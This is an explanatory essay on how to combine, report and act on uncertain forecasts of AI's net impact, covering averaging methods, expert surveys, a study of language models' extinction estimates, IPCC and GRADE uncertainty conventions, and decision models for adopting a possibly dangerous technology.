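Forecasters can often choose a method for combining forecasts by checking which one worked better in the past. That isn't possible when, for example, models predict an epidemic under a policy that a government may never adopt. For such cases, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) argue in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* that the choice should depend on why the forecasts differ. If each forecast describes a different way the world might work, the disagreement is real uncertainty, and probability averaging keeps it. If the forecasts are all imperfect versions of the same distribution, their differences are more like measurement errors, and quantile averaging lets them cancel out.

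They illustrated this with a simulated epidemic. Two models assumed that people stay immune after an infection, and two assumed that immunity wears off. The models predicted either 500 to 1,000 cases in a year, or 1,500 to 2,000 if the disease became established. Quantile averaging produced a peak between 1,000 and 1,500, in the gap between those ranges, and probability averaging scored better on 84% of the simulated results. The models' predictions for the worst week differed mainly because the models made different guesses about how fast the disease spreads. For those predictions, quantile averaging scored better on 54% of the results, and on 71% when the true speed was the average of the models' guesses.

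Optimists and pessimists about AI often disagree about how the world works. An optimist may think people will keep control of AI, and a pessimist that they won't, and neither view implies a middling outcome. Probability averaging suits that case. Quantile averaging would suit two economists who use the same growth model but estimate it from different decades of data. Cooke also recommends quantile averaging for interpolation. If experts have estimated how widely a pollutant spreads 10 km and 20 km downwind, averaging the quantiles gives a reasonable estimate for 15 km.

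*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) makes a more general case for quantile averaging. It shows that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles give the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives a lower variance. Quantile averaging also did better on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation, both when the probability average was too narrow and when it was too wide.

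Probability averaging can overstate uncertainty even if every forecaster is calibrated. Suppose AI's net impact is the sum of two independent effects, one on medicine and one on war, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. One forecaster knows only the exact medical effect, and another only the exact military effect. Each centres her forecast on the effect she knows and gives it a standard deviation of 10 to allow for the other. The average of their central estimates has a typical error of about 7. Quantile averaging gives a standard deviation of 10 and probability averaging gives about 12, so both overstate the uncertainty.

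But most people who set intervals are overconfident and make them too narrow. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) points out that averaging the quantiles of such forecasts can produce another forecast that is too narrow. Averaging the probabilities adds width, which can make up for the overconfidence. The paper proposes a method between the two. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, the added width may not be enough if overconfident forecasters also agree with each other.

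Cooke tested the methods on 49 studies in which 530 experts had answered 580 questions with known answers from their own fields. He checked whether each method's combined forecast could plausibly be calibrated.

| Method | Studies failing at the 5% level | Studies failing at the 0.1% level | Typical error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability averaging, equal weights | 2 | 1 | 43% |
| Probability averaging, more weight on accurate experts | 3 | 1 | 38% |
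| Quantile averaging | 28 | 15 | 63% |

Even perfectly calibrated forecasts would fail two or three of 49 tests at the 5% level by chance, so both forms of probability averaging did about as well as possible. Quantile averaging failed in more than half of the studies. This conflicts with the results for economic forecasts, perhaps because economists who forecast growth and inflation work from much the same statistics. In the two studies that Cooke shows in detail, some experts' 90% intervals didn't overlap. Opposed forecasts of AI's impact are more like those experts' estimates than like economic forecasts.

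### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

Cooke developed the method in the second row of the table. Experts first estimate the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for quantities whose true values the organisers know, typically ten of them. An expert's estimates get more weight if these answers are statistically consistent with good calibration and the intervals are narrow. When scored individually, only 140 of the 530 experts passed the calibration test.

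*3.6.3 More on averaging quantiles*, part of a TU Delft online course, uses an invented example to show the effect of the weights. Two experts estimate the chance that a dike will fail in severe conditions. The first four rows of the table come from the course, and the quantile averages are calculated from the experts' answers.

| Forecast of the chance of failure | 5% point | Median | 95% point |
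|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Expert B | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Probability averaging, equal weights | 2% | 46% | 90% |
| Probability averaging, 90% weight on A | 2% | 6% | 86% |
| Quantile averaging, equal weights | 39% | 45% | 50% |
| Quantile averaging, 90% weight on A | 9% | 13% | 18% |

With 90% of the weight on expert A, probability averaging gives a median close to A's, but the upper end of the interval still reflects the chance that B is right. With quantile averaging, it no longer does. With equal weights, both methods give a median of about 45%, which neither expert believes, so the median of a forecast with two peaks can be as misleading as its mean.

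Weights also change the probability of net harm. If the optimist about AI did better on the test questions and received 75% of the weight, the chance of net harm would be 25% with probability averaging and 2% with quantile averaging.

It is hard to find test questions that would settle a disagreement about AI's long-run impact. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants who were more accurate on short-term questions gave, on average, similar probabilities of long-term catastrophe to those who were less accurate, so weighting participants by that accuracy would have changed the group's estimates very little.

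Weights based on accuracy on a few questions also partly reflect luck. *Forecast combinations* reports that simple averages often beat more sophisticated weighting, largely because of errors in estimating the weights. Accuracy weighting had the best overall score in 40 of Cooke's 49 studies, but that comparison set and tested the weights on the same questions, which favours accuracy weighting.

### Discussing and revising

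In the example of medicine and war, the two forecasters could share what they know in a short conversation and add the two effects to get the exact net impact. Neither averaging method gives this answer. The benefit of sharing information is the main argument for methods such as Delphi, in which experts can revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons.

Discussion helps less when people already know the same facts but interpret them differently. Even after the debates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. People may also move towards the majority without learning anything, which makes the group look more certain than it should. Publishing people's answers from before and after the discussion, with their reasons for any changes, would help readers judge whether that happened.

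### Medians that don't add up

The median answers in the 2016 survey of AI researchers add up to only 80%. An example with three imaginary respondents shows how medians can add up to less than 100%.

| Answer | Optimist | Pessimist | Moderate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 60% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 30% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| More or less neutral | 10% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
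| On balance bad | 0% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 0% | 60% | 10% | 10% | 23% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

The median for "extremely bad" is 10%, and it would still be 10% if the pessimist had answered 99%. In this example, most of the missing probability belongs to the two extreme outcomes, which matter most to the expected net impact.

The 2023 medians add up to 75%, and scaling them up to 100% doesn't make them match the means. Dividing each median by 0.75 gives "extremely bad" a probability of 6.7%, whereas the mean was 9%. If outcomes are scored from +2 (extremely good) to −2 (extremely bad), the expected value is 0.27 using the scaled medians and 0.39 using the means.

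For a single event, the probability average is the mean, which is the group's combined probability if everyone's answer counts equally. In 2023, the mean answer to the first question about extinction or permanent disempowerment was 16.2% and the median was 5%. Trimming means dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging, and Howerton and colleagues describe taking the median as its most extreme form. Taking the median protects the result from careless answers, but it also removes the influence of people who have good reasons to be very worried. The median is still the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks.

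Showing each person's complete answer avoids the problem. *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) includes a chart of 355 researchers' answers from the 2016 survey, with one column for each person. Such a chart shows whether an average comes from broad agreement or from opposing camps.

### How precisely a survey measures opinion

A confidence interval for the average answer shows how much that average might change with a different sample of respondents. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers behind the 16.2% mean had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, and that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The table shows how the confidence interval would change with sample size if opinions stayed the same.

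| Respondents | 95% confidence interval for the mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.7% to 20.7% | 0% to 70% |
| 1,321 | 15.0% to 17.4% | 0% to 70% |
| 1,000,000 | 16.15% to 16.25% | 0% to 70% |

Surveying a million respondents would measure the average opinion almost exactly, but they would disagree as much as before, and nobody would know any more about whether AI will cause extinction. Grace and colleagues make the same point about their chart of predicted arrival dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

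The mistake is even worse when the quantity can be positive or negative. If 1,000 optimists expected +4 and 1,000 pessimists expected −4, the 95% confidence interval for their average would be about ±0.2. This could lead to a headline that researchers confidently expect almost no net impact, even though none of them expects that.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* contains both kinds of interval. The band around its HLMI forecast shows sampling error, which the team estimated by repeatedly resampling the respondents. The ranges in its chart of AI milestones, such as folding laundry, show the respondents' uncertainty about the dates. A larger survey would narrow the band, but not necessarily the ranges.

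Averages can also hide differences between groups. The combined forecast of researchers surveyed in 2016 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. The figure was 30 years for those who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Averaging works best when people make different mistakes, because these partly cancel out. Suppose 100 forecasters each make an error with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are independent, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 1. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, that standard deviation is about 7.1, roughly the same as for two independent forecasters. Adding thousands more forecasters would hardly reduce it.

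*Forecast combinations* warns that forecasts often have highly correlated errors because people rely on similar training, models and information. Such a group can agree closely and still be wrong, since a shared mistake moves everyone's answer in the same direction. Superforecasters and experts both thought it unlikely that AI would achieve gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad as soon as it did.

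AI researchers read many of the same papers and may have seen the results of earlier surveys, so their thousands of answers are not independent pieces of evidence. The researchers still disagree with one another far more than AI systems do.

### What 241 language models answered

In November 2026, Kauk put the first extinction question from the 2023 survey to 241 large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from 33 developers. Each model gave a probability, a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation, and answered five times at each reasoning setting it offered. The table compares the models' answers at their default settings with the researchers' answers. The last row is calculated from the other rows and assumes that all the answers are independent.

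| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 15.0% to 17.4% | 9.6% to 10.8% |

Taken at face value, the models' average is about twice as precise as the researchers', even though there are far fewer models. This is partly because Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which removes some random variation, whereas each researcher answered once. Judging from the paper's reliability figures, single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, still only about a quarter of the researchers'.

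A more important reason is probably that developers train their models on much of the same text, which may include published surveys of experts. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or something similar. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers train models to respond. People who ask several chatbots about the risk could therefore see a consensus that doesn't exist among human experts.

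The models can't all have copied the 10% median from the 2024 AI Impacts survey, because about half of them came out before March 2026 and AI Impacts published those results in September. But the 2023 survey had already reported a 10% median for loss of control, the cause given in 88% of the models' answers.

Some of the results are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheapest prices to 13.2% at the highest. The longest reasoning setting raised the upper end of the models' intervals by 2.7 points compared with a medium setting, but hardly changed their estimates. Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models, but no higher.

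Kauk considers whether models are starting to base their answers on knowledge of their own abilities, but says the results don't show this. Price is an imperfect measure of capability, and newer models may agree more because they share more training data. The study also used only one English prompt.

One test Kauk suggests is to train models without the published estimates and see whether their answers change. If the answers stayed near 10%, it would be less likely that the original answers were copied from those estimates. But the models would still share most of their other training data, so their answers wouldn't be 241 independent forecasts.

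## Reporting an estimate that could be positive or negative

A forecaster can estimate AI's net impact carefully and still mislead people by summarising the result badly. For example, "roughly neutral, with wide uncertainty" accurately describes any forecast with a mean near zero and a wide interval, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI will change little.

### What to include

| What to report | What readers may get wrong without it |
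|---|---|
| The definition of human-level AI, the baseline, the period and the unit | They may compare figures that answer different questions |
| The probability of net harm | They may assume it is 50% because the central estimate is near zero |
| The probability of each extreme | They may overlook a disaster that falls outside the interval |
| The median and a 90% interval | They may not know which outcomes the forecaster considers plausible |
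| Whether the outcomes fall into separate groups | They may expect something in the middle |
| Whose judgement it is and how good the evidence is | They may treat a guess as a measurement |

An imaginary forecaster could cover all of this in one paragraph. The numbers are invented.

> By human-level AI, I mean machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. I compare average human welfare in the century after they arrive with what it would be if they never arrived. On my scale, 0 means no difference, −100 means everyone dies at once, and +100 means life is twice as good. I give a 30% chance of net harm, including a 10% chance that everyone dies. I give a 14% chance that life is at least 40% better. My median is +23 and my 90% interval is −100 to +48. I expect a result between +10 and +50 if people keep control of AI (70% likely), and between −100 and −40 if they lose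 it (30% likely). These are my own judgements from limited evidence, and other forecasters disagree.

If each group of outcomes other than extinction follows a bell curve, this forecast has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 49, so the forecaster could have written "roughly neutral, with wide uncertainty". The table shows what a reader would conclude from those two numbers alone if they assumed a single bell curve.

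| | Her forecast | One bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of net harm | 30% | 50% |
| Probability of −100 or worse | 10% | 2% |
| Probability of a result within 10 points of zero | 3% | 16% |
| Probability of a result above +60 | 0.5% | 11% |

The reader would be too pessimistic about the most likely outcome and not worried enough about the worst one.

Stating the chance of extinction separately also lets readers use their own values. Someone who cares a lot about future generations might count extinction as −1,000 instead of −100. The mean would then be −90 instead of 0, and the reader could work that out without asking the forecaster.

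### Separating probability from quality of evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, must describe many uncertain effects. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells report writers to judge likelihood and confidence separately. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome. Confidence, rated from "very low" to "very high", describes how well the evidence supports a finding. It depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how much experts agree.

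People have excellent evidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but someone with no idea whether AI will be good or bad might also write "50%". In the IPCC's vocabulary, "about as likely as not" means a probability between 33% and 66%, and Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use the phrase to express a lack of knowledge.

They also have a rule for quantities that could be positive or negative because the processes behind them are poorly understood. Authors should not assign a level of confidence at all. They should describe the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and then explain what could lead to each sign. For human-level AI, the result might be:

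There is limited evidence and low agreement on whether the net impact of human-level AI would be positive or negative. It could be positive if people keep control of AI and it speeds up medical research, or negative if people lose control of it or a small group uses it to seize power.

This statement clearly doesn't predict that AI will change little, but a forecaster who gives extinction a 1% chance and one who gives it 50% could both agree with it. The guidance allows authors to publish probabilities based on a formal survey of experts if their confidence in them is high or very high. Surveys of AI researchers provide probabilities, but not grounds for that much confidence. A reasonable compromise is to publish the numbers as opinions, with the rating of the evidence beside them. This also fits the advice from Mastrandrea and colleagues to describe the tails, with numbers where possible,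 because unlikely outcomes can have large effects.

Their levels of precision start with poorly understood quantities, then move to those whose sign is known but whose size is not, and then to those whose rough size is known. This order fits AI badly, because people may know more about the size of its effects than about their sign. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts compare the size to that of electricity's effects. A report could therefore express more confidence that the effects will be large than that they will be beneficial.

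The guidance also tells authors to consider rating a cause and its effects separately. An author might be unsure when machines will outperform people at every task, but much more confident that such machines would transform the economy if they existed. A single rating for both claims would hide that difference.

### Words, percentages and framing

The IPCC attaches a range of probabilities to each word.

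| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Terms like "very unlikely" are too coarse for the worst outcomes of AI, because "very unlikely" covers both a 2% and a 10% chance that everyone dies. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance amounts to 160 million expected deaths and a 10% chance to 800 million. Mastrandrea and colleagues themselves prefer a distribution or a range of probabilities when authors have enough information to give one.

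They also warn that readers may interpret the same word differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. "Unlikely" may suggest one probability when it describes extinction and another when it describes a cure for cancer. Many readers also won't have seen the definitions. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the panel, calls the IPCC's vocabulary highly specialised.

Percentages avoid only some of these problems. People react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, so the IPCC guidance suggests stating both. The forecaster above could add that she gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving human-level AI.

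How a survey asks for a number can matter far more than how a report states it. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute published an experiment in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", next to examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so either could have caused the difference. A report of such a figure should include the wording of the question, because either median could accurately be reported as people's estimate of the risk.

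### Rating the certainty of net benefit

Medicine has a system for describing evidence about treatments that help and harm patients at the same time. More than 100 organisations have adopted GRADE, which rates the certainty of medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Alper, Oettgen and colleagues (2019), in *Defining certainty of net benefit*, propose applying those ratings to the balance of benefits and harms. Their method has six steps:

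1. Choose the outcomes to include, without counting any of them twice.
2. Decide how important each outcome is compared with the others.
3. Multiply each effect by its importance and add the results, counting harms as negative.
4. See whether the 95% interval for the total includes zero.
5. Lower the rating if the evidence for a critical outcome is weak.
6. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable judgements of importance.

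The table applies the fourth step to invented estimates of AI's net impact.

| Central estimate | 95% interval | Classification | Certainty, from the interval alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30 | +5 to +55 | Net benefit | High |
| +30 | −10 to +70 | Likely net benefit | Moderate |
| +30 | −50 to +110 | Possible net benefit | Low |
| 0 | −80 to +80 | Possibly no net benefit or harm | Very low |
| 0 | −2 to +2 | Net benefit or harm likely near zero | Moderate |

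The second row gets a better rating than the third because the central estimate is further from zero than the harmful end of the interval. The last two rows differ only in the width of the interval.

The fifth step would lower most ratings for AI. An outcome is critical if leaving it out would change the classification. If the imaginary forecaster ruled out extinction, her mean would rise from 0 to +11 and her forecast would become a "possible net benefit", so extinction is critical. The overall rating usually can't be higher than the rating for the evidence about extinction. Under GRADE, randomised trials start at high certainty and observational studies at low. Nobody has been able to study human-level AI with either method, so a rating of "very low" is hard to avoid.

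The sixth step is also a problem, because Alper and colleagues would lower the rating of any net effect that changes sign within a reasonable range of values. The mean of the 2023 AI Impacts survey changes sign within such a range, depending on how bad people consider extinction.

An estimate could also be rated "net benefit" with high certainty despite a small chance of disaster. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 2% chance and expects every other outcome to be good. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so her interval would lie entirely above zero and earn that rating. The expected net impact would still be negative for anyone who considers extinction more than 49 times as bad as the other outcomes are good on average.

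Alper and colleagues presented their method for discussion rather than as official guidance, and they had not tested it. Terayama, Okano and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of certainty of evidence*, later tried it on 20 questions from a Japanese guideline on treating sepsis. Compared with the traditional method, it rated certainty the same for 10 questions, higher for nine and lower for one. They couldn't tell whether the higher ratings were justified. That matters for AI because the main mistake to avoid there is being too certain about whether the net impact is positive or negative.

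### When "little to no effect" is the wrong label

GRADE's current approach to single outcomes starts from the smallest effect that patients would consider important. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of corticosteroids for pneumonia, which prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. If the smallest important effect is 10 deaths per 1,000, the rating goes down because the interval includes unimportant effects, but if it is 5, the rating stays the same.

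When the central estimate is smaller than the threshold, users rate how certain they are of "little to no effect". If the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, they usually lower that rating by two levels and use a word like "may" instead of "likely".

This works well for a treatment whose effect has one most plausible value, but it would badly misrepresent the imaginary forecaster's view. Her mean is zero, which is below any threshold, and her interval includes both large benefits and large harms. Applying the rules mechanically would lead her to report that "human-level AI may make little to no difference", even though she gives a result within 10 points of zero only a 3% chance. She could avoid this by separately rating the outcomes in which people keep control of AI and those in which they don't.

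She would still need to decide what counts as a small effect. *GRADE Guidance* (2025) offers two ways to set such thresholds for health outcomes: calculating them from how much an outcome affects a patient's quality of life, or asking decision makers directly. Asking decision makers would be easier to adapt to AI, and it would also show whether two people who call the impact "small" mean the same thing.

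### Charts

The most familiar chart for an average with uncertainty is a bar with a whisker above and below it. For the imaginary forecaster, the bar would have no height, because her mean is zero. Whiskers based on the standard deviation would run from −80 to +80. That range includes +80, which she considers almost impossible, and leaves out extinction, which she gives a 10% chance. Using her 5% and 95% points would fix the whiskers, but the chart would still draw attention to zero.

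A density curve shows which outcomes are more probable than others. Hers would have one hump around −55 and a larger one around +30, with almost nothing between them. Extinction needs a separate bar, since it is a single point and a smooth curve would spread it over nearby outcomes. Readers also have to know that the area under the curve, not its height, represents probability. A hump containing 20% of the probability can be as tall as one containing 70% if the larger one is three and a half times as wide.

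Unlike the previous two charts, a chart with one column per respondent, such as the one Grace made of the 2016 survey, shows whether people agree. Each outcome has its own colour. If 100 researchers each gave "extremely good" and "extremely bad" a 50% chance, the chart would show 100 columns, each half one colour and half another. If instead 50 were certain of the best outcome and 50 of the worst, the average answers would be the same, but the chart would show two blocks of solid colour.

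These charts become crowded when a survey is large. The 2,704 people who answered the five-part question in 2023 would each get half a pixel on a chart 1,352 pixels wide. Showing a random sample would solve this, as Grace and colleagues did in their chart of arrival dates for high-level machine intelligence, which shows some individual forecasts next to the average. Colours also can't show how much worse one outcome is than another, so a 5% band for extinction looks no more serious than a 5% band for "more or less neutral".

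A chart of scenarios has the opposite weakness. It might show income per person over time, with one line rising steeply after a benign breakthrough in AI and another dropping to zero because everyone has died. No reader would think the forecast was neutral, but two lines of equal thickness make the outcomes look equally likely, and a line between them for steady growth can look like a compromise. Writing a probability next to each line would prevent both mistakes.

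| Chart | What it shows well | Main weakness for net impact |
|---|---|---|
| Bar with symmetric whiskers | The average | Hides separate groups of outcomes |
| Density curve | The shape of one forecast | Needs a separate mark for extinction |
| One column per respondent | Agreement and disagreement | Doesn't show how bad each outcome is |
| Scenario lines | What each future would look like | Shows no probabilities unless someone adds them |

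### A survey result reported as the wrong quantity

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from the first surveys of its standing panel. The average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. In the rapid scenario, AI would outcompete any human software engineer and finish years of research in days or weeks.

The institute had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose, at the end of 2030, each of three scenarios as the best match for progress by then. Critics pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. Similarly, predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from saying the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

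One critic illustrated how far apart the two could be. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 20% will choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share of votes is:

(0.23 × 90%) + (0.77 × 20%) = 36%

The institute scored answers by squared error, which rewards people for giving the mean, so this panellist should answer 36%. If it had used absolute error, the best answer would have been the median, 20%. The same belief could therefore appear in the results as 20%, 23% or 36%.

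An answer of 23% is just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that the respondent is sure 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", or that they see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. At least one respondent later said he had misread the question, so the published average probably mixes answers to different questions.

The "best match" wording was also a problem. Respondents had to choose among three scenarios, and even the slow one included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, so a world with much less progress would still count as "slow". According to one of the institute's researchers, some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

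The institute accepted both criticisms. It changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario, and agreed to make clear that the question asked about the best match. Its researchers defended the question itself, saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. They also argued that the mistake barely affected the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence.

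These are good reasons to ask about votes, but the probabilities still can't be recovered. The critic proposed asking for the probability directly and adding a second question about votes that could be scored. This would make the survey longer, which the institute's researchers say can lower the quality of the answers.

Reports on net impact can confuse the share of experts who expect net harm with the average probability experts give it. If 30 out of 100 experts are certain of net harm and the rest are certain of net benefit, the share and the average probability are both 30%. If all 100 give net harm a 40% chance, the average probability rises to 40% but the share falls to zero, and a headline could truthfully say that no expert thinks net harm is the more likely result.

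## Decisions when the sign of the outcome is uncertain

People who read a forecast of AI's net impact may have to decide whether to build human-level AI, how fast, and with what precautions. If the expected net impact is zero, building it is as good as never building it for someone who measures outcomes in utility, has to choose once, and can neither learn more nor improve the odds. Few real decisions meet all of these conditions.

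### Aversion to risk

Most people would refuse a coin toss that either wins or loses them $10,000, although its expected value is zero. The sure equivalent of a gamble is the certain outcome that a person considers exactly as good. If the outcomes follow a bell curve and the person's risk aversion doesn't change with how well off they are:

sure equivalent = mean − ½ × risk aversion × variance

Suppose net impact has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, and the decision-maker's risk aversion is 0.1. The certainty equivalent is 0 − (½ × 0.1 × 16) = −0.8, so they would accept a guaranteed loss of up to 0.8 to avoid the gamble. Doubling the standard deviation to 8 would raise the acceptable loss to 3.2.

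For other distributions, the same risk aversion, a, gives different answers even if the mean and standard deviation are the same. The general method is to average e^(−a × outcome), take the natural logarithm and divide by −a. The table applies this method to the three hypothetical forecasts that could all be written as "0 ± 4".

| Forecast | Sure equivalent, risk aversion 0.1 | Sure equivalent, risk aversion 0.5 |
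|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | −0.80 | −4.0 |
| Likely gain (80% chance of +2, 20% of −8) | −0.95 | −4.8 |
| Likely loss (80% chance of −2, 20% of +8) | −0.65 | −1.6 |

A very cautious person would pay three times as much to avoid the likely gain as to avoid the likely loss, because only the likely gain has a possible outcome of −8.

Subtracting a penalty for risk is only appropriate when outcomes are measured in units such as income. Utility in Jones's 2024 model already accounts for risk aversion through the parameter γ, so subtracting a penalty from it would count risk aversion twice.

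Risk aversion doesn't always count against AI, because the world without it is risky too. Suppose welfare would average 100 in both cases, with a standard deviation of 6 without AI and 5 with it, because AI removes some other dangers. With a risk aversion of 0.1, the certainty equivalent (the guaranteed welfare a person would value equally) is 98.2 without AI and 98.75 with it. A cautious person should therefore prefer the world with AI, even though its net impact looks like a pure gamble, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 7.8 if the two outcomes are uncorrelated.

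### Learning the sign before an irreversible step

Even someone who doesn't mind risk has a reason to learn more before building human-level AI. Suppose it is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, and nobody can undo it once it exists. Building it now has an expected value of zero. If a study could reveal the sign beforehand, people would build it only in the good case, which would raise the expected value to 50, so the study is worth 50. A study that gave the right answer 80% of the time would be worth 30.

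The PT-AI group's survey answers averaged +0.05. If people could learn whether the outcome would be good or bad, and stop whenever it would be bad, the expected value would be +0.58, more than ten times as high.

Economists have studied this problem since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considered whether to develop a natural area whose future value is unknown. In an example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, preserving a forest is worth 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. Waiting and then clearing it for farmland is worth 140 in either case.

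Suppose the two cases are equally likely and clearing the forest now is worth 200 for certain. Preserving it forever is worth 190 on average, so clearing it now looks better in a simple comparison. But waiting to see which case holds gives either 320 or 140, an average of 230. The quasi-option value is the extra 30 compared with the better of the two immediate choices.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the 1974 model and shows that this value is never negative, since people can always ignore what they learn. The value also doesn't depend on risk aversion. But it doesn't include every disadvantage of waiting, and it is zero if people learn nothing by waiting.

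Quasi-option value, the value of learning more before committing, varies a lot from case to case. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents valued learning more before committing at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

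Waiting can also have irreversible effects. In climate policy, it avoids spending money that nobody can recover, but it allows warming that may be just as irreversible. Similarly, if human-level AI would cure diseases, people it could have saved would die during a delay.

### How fast to adopt a technology that may cause a disaster

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a technology that can spread through the whole economy. Their model makes these assumptions:

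- The new technology improves faster than the old one, whether or not anyone uses it.
- It may or may not have a disaster in store. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random time.
- After a disaster, every sector still using the technology suffers damage, which is larger the more capable the technology is.
- Some sectors can't switch back.
- Society doesn't mind risk, but it discounts the future.

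Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one. In the main example, the initial chance is 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After t years without one, the chance that one is still to come is:

0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output from using it exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. In the example, half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The table, calculated from Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, shows the best level of adoption if the new technology improves by 2.6% or 3.8% a year.

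| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still to come | Sectors that should have switched, 2.6% | Sectors that should have switched, 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

The result is that, after the early years, society should adopt a more capable technology more slowly than a less capable one, because it does more damage if it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of its benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

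Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, because they don't pay for all the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a company counts only the square root of the damage, so it treats damage of 4 as 2. After 30 years of 2.6% growth, 92% of sectors would then have switched, instead of 29%. Taxes on use could slow adoption. A regulator could also keep the technology out of the sectors where it might do the most harm until the risk looks low enough.

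The 40 to 60 years in this example are not a recommendation for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman describe their work as a first attempt and say that people know very little about the true values of its inputs. The model may also understate the cost of delay, since real technologies usually improve partly through use. It fits misuse better than extinction, because in the model society survives a disaster and can switch some sectors back.

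### When learning requires use

In that model, people learn about the danger just by waiting. Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the case for delay depends on this assumption. A laboratory test may not reveal how a social media algorithm changes people's behaviour once millions of them use it. If people learn about harms only through use, delay also postpones learning.

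His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first is proportional to how widely people use AI. Suppose using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 10 per period and causes damage of 30 per period if it turns out to be harmful. The table shows how widely society should use AI in the first period, assuming no discounting.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
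|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

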